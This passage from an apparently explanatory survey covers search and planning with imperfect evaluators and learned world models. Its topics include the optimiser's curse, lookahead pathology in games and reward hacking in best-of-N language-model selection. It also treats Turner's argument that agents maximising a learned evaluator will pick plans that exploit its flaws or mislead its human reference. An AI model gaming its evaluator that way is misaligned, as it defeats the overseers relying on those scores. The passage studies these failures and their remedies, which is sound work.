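| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | n/a | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

A model that predicted that nothing moves would have an error of 1. The agent had 50 steps in each case. The more accurate versions planned better for near goals, but the least accurate version did best by far for distant ones. On average, the two more accurate versions finished farther from distant goals than random actions did, although they reached those goals more often. With 150 steps, the least accurate version reached 80% of distant goals, while the others reached 14% and 26%.

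Model accuracy may not be the cause. The two versions that failed use the last three images as context, while the early version uses only one. The early version also had different training settings, and Singh trained each of the new versions only once. The distant goals were also unusual, since nearly all came from recordings in which the original agent ran out of time before reaching its own target.

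Longer rollouts can't explain the difference between near and distant goals either. The planner searched 25 steps ahead in both tasks, so a distant goal usually lay beyond the end of any single rollout. The accurate versions tended to overshoot. The planner scores only where a rollout ends, and Singh suggests that a more accurate model separates good and bad actions more sharply, which leads the planner to choose nearly maximal movements. Singh has not tested this explanation, but if it is right, the problem lies in how the planner chose among its predictions.

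## Choosing badly among predicted futures

A planner can predict every outcome correctly and still choose badly, because it ranks outcomes by their estimated value, and the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a planner with a perfect internal model looks two pushes ahead in the Sokoban corridor and scores positions by the box's distance from the target. It will rate the trapped box as highly as the box that is one push from the target.

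### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner might compare $N$ plans that are all truly worth 0, using estimates that are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, it picks the one whose value it overestimates most. On average, that plan appears to be worth 1.54 when there are 10 plans, 2.51 when there are 100, and 3.24 when there are 1,000. This average keeps growing with $N$ but never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$.

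Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name and showed that it doesn't depend on the plans being equally good. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate. Call the chosen plan $c$ and the truly best plan $b$. Then

$$\mu_c - V_c \;\le\; \mu_c - V_b \;\le\; \mu_b - V_b.$$

The first step holds because the chosen plan has the highest estimate, and the second because no plan is truly better than $b$. The estimate for $b$ is right on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The chosen plan therefore turns out worse than its estimate on average, unless the planner always picks the best plan.

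The disappointment shrinks when the plans' true values are further apart. For three plans spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an average disappointment of 0.54 and a 73% chance of picking the best plan. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave a disappointment of 0.22 at one standard deviation, which was much too low.

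Disappointment alone doesn't make a choice bad. Suppose the plans' true values also vary, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Plans compared | Apparent value of the chosen plan | Its true value | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The planner is wrong by more and more, but comparing more plans still gets it a better one.

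The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the planner should expect a plan to be worth before evaluating it. If true values have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m).$$

In the table, the fraction is one half, and multiplying each apparent value by it gives the true value. This correction shrinks equally noisy estimates by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same, but it can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. With the same prior, suppose plan A has an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5, and plan B has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2. The corrected estimates are 1.6 for A and 0.6 for B, so the planner should choose A.

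*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction's guarantee fails if the planner's prior differs from the distribution of true values. If the planner in the table assumed that true values had a standard deviation of 3, it would multiply its estimates by 0.9 and still expect 3.19 from the best-looking of 100 plans, almost twice what it would get. The formula also needs the size of the error for each plan, but a learned evaluator may be badly wrong about an unusual plan without giving any sign of it.

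Another remedy is to choose a plan with one set of estimates and then judge it with an independent set. This removes the disappointment but doesn't prevent bad choices. Q-learning needs a similar remedy because it updates each value estimate using the highest of its own estimates for the next step. Overestimates get into the training targets, so a network can learn inflated values before it plans with them. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it.

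### When deeper search gives worse moves

A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backward, assuming that each player will pick their best move. This procedure is called minimax. In chess, looking further ahead generally improves the choice, and people long assumed that it always did so in other games too.

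The computer scientist Dana Nau proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) that in an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random, as long as the search stops before the end of the game. As the depth increases, good and bad moves become likely to receive the same score, and the program then has to pick among them at random.

Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, use simple arithmetic to explain how errors can grow. Suppose each position offers two moves, and an evaluator that labels positions as won or lost is wrong 10% of the time. The program looks one move beyond a position and judges the two positions that follow, rather than the position itself.

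- If both moves win, the program is wrong only when it misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time.
- If one move wins and the other loses, it is wrong 9% of the time.
- If both moves lose, it is wrong when it misjudges either, which happens 19% of the time.

Looking ahead therefore helps when the player has a winning move and hurts when the player has none. Any game that both sides can win contains positions where the player has no winning move, so Wilson and colleagues expect deeper search to hurt play in parts of every interesting game.

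Nau then found the effect in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for other purposes. The board is a grid of random 1s and 0s. Players take turns cutting it in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding a half until one square remains, which decides the winner. The evaluator counts the remaining 1s. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) compared this game with a version in which the squares are related, so that positions close together in the game tree tend to be similarly strong. The table shows how often minimax chose correctly 14 moves from the end, when one move won and the other lost.

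| Moves searched | Pearl's game | Version with related squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |
| 8 | 56% | 96% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

A search 13 moves deep solves the game. At shallower depths, looking further ahead in Pearl's game reduces the program's performance to chance, even though the evaluator is much more accurate near the end of the game. In chess, as in the second version, a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, which is probably one reason chess programs benefit from deeper search.

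Later work found that the problem also gets worse when there are many available moves and when the evaluator gives only a few distinct scores. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) explains that each round of minimax discards extreme scores. If there were few distinct scores at the start, soon only two are left, and this happens faster when each position has more moves.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found situations where looking ahead does harm in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. But the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that such cases are infrequent in practice. Looking further ahead may also help too little to justify the extra computation. In *Depth or Description?* (2026), which studies agents that choose what questions to ask, looking several questions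 ahead helped on tasks built to need it but rarely on real data.

Wilson and colleagues propose a search that tracks its own probability of error and evaluates a position directly wherever looking further would be less reliable. In their experiments, the search never got worse with depth. But it assumes that the evaluator's error rate is known and that its errors are independent, whereas real evaluators tend to misjudge related positions together. The method also can't skip branches as ordinary minimax can, so it searches less deeply in the same time.

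### Traps hidden by averages

AlphaGo and MuZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play instead of examining every reply. In the most common version, UCT, each move's score is the average result of the lines that passed through it, and the search next tries the move with the highest value of

$$\text{average result} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}},$$

where $n$ is the number of visits to the position, $n_a$ is the number of visits to the move, and $c$ sets how much the search explores moves it has rarely tried.

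A search that averages over the opponent's replies can miss a single strong one. Suppose a move allows 30 replies, of which 29 lose for the opponent and one wins by force. If the search samples the replies evenly, the move appears to win about 97% of the time, although a competent opponent will always find the refutation. The search should eventually concentrate on that reply, but this can take many samples. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) calls such positions shallow traps. It reports that they are surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmaster games, but considers them unlikely in Go. In chess, minimax could identify the traps, but UCT, a sampling-based search, could not, and it spent much of its time exploring far deeper lines than it needed. This is consistent with sampling succeeding first in Go while minimax remained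 dominant in chess.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) showed in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that UCT can choose worse moves when it searches more. They built artificial games in which a winning player always has at least one good move, and each of the other moves is a mistake with a fixed probability. When that probability was 100%, more search reduced accuracy in every setting they tried. At 90%, the harm was clearest when many moves were available and UCT explored a lot. At 50%, the harm almost disappeared.

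Averaging causes this even if the evaluator is perfect. The table is for a game with two moves per position, only one of which is good for a player who is winning. It shows the share of later positions that are truly won for the player about to move.

| Moves ahead | After the good move | After the bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 63% |
| 6 | 69% | 66% |

If the search spreads its samples evenly, most of them soon come from depths where the two moves look alike. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT spreads its samples this way when $c$ is large enough. Their proof requires $c$ to be about 330 for a search of only 100 positions, far above normal settings, but in their experiments the harm appeared at much lower values.

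They also estimated that in 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move would change the result. However, chess positions vary a great deal, while the artificial games had the same probability of a mistake throughout. Whether UCT gets worse when given more time in real games is still an open question. The Sokoban network also did slightly worse with too many thinking steps, but nobody has shown that any of these mechanisms was responsible.

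### Language models with a learned judge

A simple way to use test-time compute is best-of-$N$, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the best one is kept. For tasks without an exact check, the best answer is usually chosen using a reward model, a network trained to score answers, or a verifier, a network trained to judge whether a solution or a step in it is correct.

With the random errors of the optimiser's curse, more candidates would keep helping. Learned judges make a different kind of error, because some unusual answers reliably get high scores that they don't deserve. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 69% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but happen to score above everything else. If the judge ranks the rest correctly, the chance of picking a right answer is

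$$0.99^N - 0.69^N.$$

The chance of selecting a right answer is 30% with one candidate, 88% with ten, 37% with a hundred and less than 1% with five hundred. At first, extra candidates mostly raise the chance of including a right answer, but later they mostly raise the chance of including a wrong one that fools the judge.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented this rise and fall in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected outputs more strongly for high scores from the smaller models, the large model's score rose and then fell.

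*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of a best-of-$N$ answer changes direction at most once as $N$ grows, either from rising to falling or from falling to rising. This makes the best $N$ easy to search for, but only if someone can measure true quality on a sample of answers.

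The fall can be large. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, generated up to 512 answers per question with a small Llama model and tested three ways of choosing among them. The first picked the answer with the highest reward model score. The second, which they call caution, reduced that score by a penalty for unusual answers. The third ignored the score and picked the answer with the smallest penalty. The table gives each method's highest accuracy at any number of answers $N$, followed by its accuracy at $N = 512$.

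| Test | Reward model's score | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty comes from a second network, trained to predict the reward model's activations on ordinary answers to GSM8K questions. This network predicts poorly on answers unlike those, so its error indicates where the reward model is likely to be unreliable. The method has the same purpose as shrinking noisy estimates more than reliable ones. On the two harder tests, the model did better without the reward model's score altogether. The penalty can also count against correct answers that are unusual.

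A different rule, soft best-of-$N$, chooses an answer at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. A larger $\lambda$ favors high scores more strongly. Choosing this way, rather than always taking the top answer, reduces the chance that an inflated score determines the choice, but it also discards some of the judge's useful information. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the rule on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. With 75 candidate actions, the rule helped modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of scoring error.

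### Searching a tree of steps

A verifier can also guide a solution while the model is writing it. In beam search, the model proposes several next steps, the verifier scores the partial solutions, and the model continues only from the few that score highest. A mistake by the verifier does more harm here, because the search can't return to a path it has dropped.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with writing complete solutions independently. It used two 7-billion-parameter language models and counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was right. On school maths, with a verifier that judged individual steps, beam search was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one solution. It was already behind at 16 solutions, and at 32 it was behind by about 5 points.

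The reversal was worse on hard problems, where people would most want search to help. With a verifier that estimated the chance of reaching a right answer, the change from one solution to 32 was as follows for competition problems:

| Problems | Beam search's lead with 1 solution | With 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Hardest level | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
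| Hardest level, left out of training | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

The researchers traced 77% to 89% of this search's failures to selection. In these cases, the model had written a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, but the verifier ranked it too low for the search to keep it. Adding randomness to the selection kept at least one such partial solution up to about 12 percentage points more often.

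These figures show whether a right answer was available, but not whether anyone could identify it. Writing many independent solutions works well for a mathematical proof or a program with good tests, because an exact checker can pick out a correct one, but the choice among essays or business plans still depends on a fallible judge.

Language models can also search in their own written reasoning, without a separate verifier. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the lines of play that models wrote out in a board game, then tested which parts best predicted the final move. The models wrote out deeper lines, but their choices fit a rule that scored only the positions immediately after each candidate move. Leela similarly finds some winning moves in its middle layers and then overrides them. Better predictions would not help either system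 much unless it also gave them more weight.

### Turner's case against maximising evaluations

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues more generally against designing agents to search for the plan that an evaluator scores highest. Suppose designers want an agent that makes diamonds, so they train an evaluator to predict how many diamonds a wise person would expect from a plan, and build an agent that looks for the plan with the highest score. Turner objects that this agent is aligned with the evaluations and not with making diamonds. Among all possible plans, some would score extremely well only because they exploit a flaw in the evaluator, perhaps with a description that would mislead the person it imitates. A thorough enough search will select those plans over any that score well without exploiting a flaw, and a more capable agent will be better at finding them. In an interview with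 the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner had already suggested that if an agent used an objective function to grade every outcome, very few such functions would lead it to choose a non-catastrophic one.

Turner would rather have an agent that wants diamonds and evaluates plans only as a means to get them. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid fooling its own evaluations, because choosing an overrated plan may get it fewer diamonds.

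No real agent searches all plans, and one that compares ten sensible proposals will rarely find one that its evaluator overrates. In the earlier example, choosing among ten candidates gave the right answer 88% of the time. But someone has to keep the search limited. An agent that selects plans for high scores has no reason of its own to keep that limit, because more search always looks better by those scores.

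Others answer that evaluators can improve, and that they only have to be right about the plans an agent considers. Maximising a score doesn't cause this problem in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. But most of what people want from AI systems has no exact definition, and an evaluator that is good enough for one agent may fail when a stronger agent searches for plans it scores highly.

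The most serious reply is that planning needs some kind of evaluation. When an agent has nobody to imitate and can't rely on trial and error, it must choose plans by a learned estimate of how good their results would be. An agent that seeks diamonds must still recognise them in its predictions, and it can make mistakes in doing that too.

The best-of-$N$ experiments support Turner's warning about strong selection. The language model wasn't trying to fool the judge, but accuracy still fell when the procedure drew enough answers and kept the one the judge scored highest. The experiments don't test whether an agent with the right goal would avoid such plans. Planning without a separate evaluator may remove the incentive to fool one, but the Sokoban network offers a little evidence that such a planner can still choose the wrong plan. Researchers have found no separate evaluator in the network,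 yet they could get it to choose the longer of two routes.

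## When search finds the model's mistakes

A planner that compares many plans tends to choose one it overrates, as in the optimiser's curse. If the overrating comes from its internal model, the planner predicts a future that will not occur in the environment. A longer search can make this worse because it has more chances to find a plan that scores well due to the model's errors. Model exploitation means optimising a plan or policy until it does well in the model because of those errors, but badly in reality.

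### A game without fireballs

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a clear case in their 2018 paper *World Models*, which shares its title with the later survey. They used a version of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the agent. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then ran the second network as a game and trained a small policy inside it.

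In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from ever firing during some games. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. These tricks don't work in the real game. The policy received the predicting network's internal state as input, which probably made them easier to find.

To make the model harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber had it predict a range of possible next frames and pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is.

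| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | n/a | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policy was nearly perfect in the model but no better than random play in the real game. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and what the policy learned in the model also worked in the real game. A trick that relies on one precise error works less reliably when the model's responses vary.

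In the top row, at a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never fire whatever the agent does, so training there can't teach a policy to dodge. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation than this row, which doesn't really involve a trick. The table also shows that nobody could have found the best temperature using the model alone, since scores in the model fall as the temperature rises.

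In this case the search happened during training, and the finished policy did not plan. A planner that searches its model as it acts can run into the same problem with every new plan.

### A plan that gets worse as the search continues

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often this happens. In their main task, Wall, an agent must go through a door between two rooms to reach the position shown in a goal image. An internal model, DINO-WM, represents each image as a set of numbers called the latent state and predicts how this state changes after each block of five actions. Each plan has five blocks.

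The planner uses a standard search called the cross-entropy method (CEM):

1. Sample 300 action sequences from a probability distribution.
2. Predict where each sequence ends, and compute its predicted cost, the distance between the predicted final state and the goal.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Fit the distribution to those 30 and start again.

After 30 iterations, the planner executes the mean of the distribution. On 148 problems, Tian and colleagues instead executed the plan after every iteration. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, which applies the same formula to the frame the agent actually reached, started to rise after iteration 11.

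The predicted cost of a plan $a$ is its true cost plus the model's error:

$$\hat{c}(a) = c(a) + \epsilon(a).$$

In early iterations, the candidates differ greatly in true cost, so keeping those with the lowest predicted costs removes bad plans. Later, the remaining candidates all seem to end near the goal, and the differences in their predicted costs are increasingly due to prediction error. Tian and colleagues measured this by executing 50 candidates from the same iteration. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates reflected a difference in true cost. At iteration 20, the average was 44%.

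CEM also draws each new set of candidates from around the previous set's highest scorers. If those scored well because of an error in the model, the search moves toward the plans that benefit most from that error. Best-of-$N$ selection samples from a fixed distribution, so it can only exploit errors that affect the plans it happens to sample.

On Wall, the researchers traced the error to the recorded data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the position, although its error on held-out data looked normal. As a result, the search chose actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the success rate of the final plan rose from 0.39 to 0.82. Because this most dramatic result comes from a faulty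 dataset, it is a poor guide to the typical size of the effect. It still shows the risk of relying on average prediction error.

### How often planners lose a solution

Tian and colleagues also counted the problems that a planner solved at some iteration but failed with its final plan. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some iteration but lost 64 of them, or 52%. In 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved. In the other six, it lost at most 8%.

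The table shows some of these combinations. MPPI is another sampling-based planner. The last column gives results with the researchers' proposed repair.

| Model and task | Planner | Solved problems later lost | Final success | Final success with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher (robot arm) | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
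| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube (moving a cube) | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT (pushing a block) | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

This measure is harsh because a problem counts as solved if any one of the plans succeeded, perhaps by luck. On Cube, CEM lost 16% of the problems it had solved, but its overall success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.64 because it solved other problems in the meantime. The fall on Wall is much too large to explain this way.

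### Why the predictions look fine

One remedy is to detect bad plans and discard them. Tian and colleagues tried several scores for detecting bad plans and measured each by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of the other prediction-based measures scored only 0.63. These measures fail because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted outcomes look successful. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real frame would be.

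Scores based on the planned actions were slightly better on Wall, where many bad plans used actions larger than any in the training data. Limiting actions to the range in the data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but slightly lowered it on Cube, where few actions were out of range. A model can also mispredict the outcome of a sequence even when each action in it is ordinary.

The researchers' fix is the round-trip check. They train a small network on consecutive real frames to infer which actions led from one to the next. During planning, this network infers the actions from the predicted states. If they differ from the planned actions, the planner adds a penalty to the predicted cost.

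The network infers only the sum of the five actions in each block, because many different sequences connect the same two states. In the TwoRoom task, a network could predict the sum almost perfectly from the two states, but it predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average would. Penalising mismatches in individual actions would therefore also penalise good plans.

The check raised CEM's success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76 without correcting the data, and added only 0.2% to planning time. It can work even if it doesn't identify bad plans reliably, as long as it penalises them enough, on average, to outweigh the advantage that the model wrongly gives them. But when the planner rarely lost solutions, the check didn't help significantly and sometimes made results worse.

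### Too much search or too little

A planner can also fail because it searches too little. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, distinguished the two cases by calculating the planner's predicted cost for a solution they knew would work. If that cost was lower than every candidate's, the search had missed a plan that scored better. Otherwise, the model had scored a failing plan at least as well as a working one.

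On PushT, too little search explained 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the model's ranking was at fault in all 67 failures. The method of measuring cost was sound there, because the cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to the frames the arm actually reached. When applied to the model's predictions, the AUROC was only 0.54.

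More search helped on PushT but not on Metaworld. With four times as many candidates, DINO-WM's successes on PushT rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43.

Jia and colleagues then kept the PushT tasks and planner the same but made the model less precise by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The share of failures due to the model's ranking rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. This is good evidence that the model's accuracy, more than the type of task, determines whether a planner fails by exploiting the model's mistakes.

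They also attributed 19 of 25 failures on Wall to too little search, which seems to conflict with the findings of Tian and colleagues. Both findings can be correct, because a search can end on a plan that the model overrates and miss a sound plan that it would have rated even higher.

Other tests give mixed results. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, varied the number of improvement steps in a single planning decision. The planner solved 9 of 16 cases with 4 steps, 8 with 8 steps and 7 with 12. In the two cases it lost as steps were added, the extra steps had found a plan with a better predicted score, but both cases began from the same scene. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all the planners it tested were overoptimistic by nearly the same amount, and found no evidence that combining gradient-based search with sampling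 exploited the model more than sampling alone.

### Reversed rankings

These experiments show how often particular planners exploit particular models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether any imperfect model can be safe from exploitation. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected discounted return of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ for its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

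$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi).$$

In other words, an agent that switches from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ does better according to the model but worse in reality. The definition depends only on how the policies are ranked, so a model that halved every policy's value would be very inaccurate but still safe in this sense.

The paper proves that when the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same value. The proof compares the direction of small change that improves a policy fastest under the model with the direction that improves it fastest in reality. If the two differ, some small change improves the policy under the model but worsens it in reality. A small step along that change and one in the opposite direction then produce two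 policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. Avoiding this requires the two directions to agree everywhere, and the paper shows that the two rankings must then be identical.

The result still holds when the agent is limited to policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best possible, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same way, but with a mistaken reward function in place of a mistaken model. The new paper derives both their main impossibility result and its own from the same theorem. It also shows that every case of exploitation corresponds to a case of hacking, because for any two policies that the model ranks wrongly, one can construct a reward function that ranks them wrongly in the real environment.

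The converse is false. Suppose the intended reward function rewards pressing a red button in every state, and the mistaken one rewards pressing a blue button in every state. An agent can hack the mistaken reward by pressing blue, but no error about how states change could make pressing blue look better than pressing red under the intended reward.

The two problems also differ when the agent has only a finite list of policies. For reward hacking, one can nearly always find a reward function that ranks the policies differently from the intended one but never reverses its ranking. There is no such guarantee for models. The paper's counterexample is harmless, though, because every possible model ranks its three policies correctly. Nobody has worked out which finite lists are safe.

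### How far ahead is safe

A reversed pair might differ by a trivial amount, so the paper also defines exploitability with a tolerance $e$. A model is exploitable beyond the tolerance if $\pi$ does better than $\pi'$ by more than $e$ in the real environment, but worse by more than $e$ in the model.

Suppose an agent on a ledge receives a reward of 1 at every step until it falls. Stepping left is safe and stepping right carries a 1% chance of falling, but the agent's model swaps these risks. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, always stepping left is worth 11 and always stepping right is worth 10, but the model values them at 10 and 11 respectively. The gap is 1 in both cases, and it would be larger with a longer horizon.

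The general result uses $d$, the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has the right rewards, no reversal can exceed the tolerance as long as the effective horizon is at most

$$H = \frac{(1+e) + \sqrt{(1-e)^2 + 4e/d}}{2}.$$

The proof starts from Lobel and Parr's tight limit on value errors. If a reversal exceeds $e$ on both sides, the two policies' value errors must add up to more than $2e$, so at least one must exceed $e$. The safe horizon $H$ is the point where the limit reaches $e$. The ledge example shows that nobody can improve on $H$ without further assumptions.

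With a tolerance of 1, an error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Planning about ten times as far therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate. This assumes the tolerance stays fixed while the highest possible return grows. If the tolerance is instead 10% of that return, the required accuracy grows only in proportion to the horizon.

| Model error $d$ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the highest possible return |
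|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

Even within the safe horizon, the planner can lose up to $2e$, because the definition ignores pairs between which the model is nearly indifferent.

These theorems cover the worst case, so they are little help in predicting how well a typical planner will do. The first shows that a reversed pair exists, but a search may never reach it, and the policy the model ranks highest may still be the best one in reality. The second gives an upper bound on the size of a reversal, which can be far too high. In one small environment with a discount factor of 0.9, the model had an error of 0.81 and the bound was 8.79, but the largest reversal among the policies considered was 0.66.

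Like the simulation lemma, the second theorem is hard to apply to a learned model, because $d$ is the largest error over all states and actions. A single badly wrong prediction can shrink the safe horizon to nearly $1+e$. Yet CEM lost none of its solutions on PointMaze, where plans were many steps long.

The theorems suggest that a somewhat more accurate model won't end the problem by itself. Greater accuracy makes the reversals smaller and usually harder for a search to find, but it doesn't remove them all unless the model ranks every policy correctly.

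### What ensembles and penalties catch

Most of the older remedies come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Exploitation is especially dangerous there because the agent can't try its plan and correct the model. A common approach is to train an ensemble of separate models and distrust predictions on which they disagree. They tend to disagree where they had little data.

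Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ converts it into lost return. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error, a policy's penalised return in the model can't exceed its return in reality, so exploiting the model can't pay. In practice, MOPO takes $u$ from the most uncertain member of an ensemble, an estimate for which Yu and colleagues concede they have no guarantee.

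The penalty can make a large difference. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to run at an angle from recordings of robots rewarded for running straight ahead. It scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run. But on one dataset for a hopping robot, the penalty reduced the score from 56 to 24.

*MOReL* (2020) is stricter than MOPO: it divides situations into known and unknown, and any step into an unknown one ends the rollout with a large penalty. MOPO's softer penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to known situations, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used a soft penalty to train policies for real robots. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*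 (2025) found that such a penalty was not enough to keep a robot safe, especially in the harder setting it tested.

Ensembles miss errors that all their members share. On Wall, every model trained on the same faulty positions would learn the same wrong distance. Penalising disagreement among five models still raised success from 0.39 to 0.61, perhaps because the models also disagreed about unusually large actions, but the round-trip check reached 0.76. As *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out, the spread of an ensemble's predictions also reflects both real randomness and gaps in what the models have learned. Penalising the spread can therefore discourage an agent from taking a gamble whose odds are well understood.

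Some of the apparent success of these penalties has another explanation. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true rules of the environment. With no model error left, the penalties fell to zero, and the methods failed on most tasks.

The cause was short rollouts. An agent could reach some states only on the last step of a rollout, so it never tried actions from them or corrected its value estimates there. It used those estimates to update others, and values grew without limit, although the rewards in the model were not inflated. The penalties had been suppressing this problem too, so a good score with a penalty doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have exploited the model.

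A planner can also penalise whole plans for being unfamiliar. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) describe planning as an agent's adversarial attack on its own model. In a simulated chemical reactor, their planner without the penalty found abrupt valve movements that looked fine in the model but broke the pressure limit when carried out. To prevent this, they trained a network to remove noise from recorded trajectories. The network makes larger corrections to unfamiliar trajectories, so the planner uses the size of the correction as a penalty.

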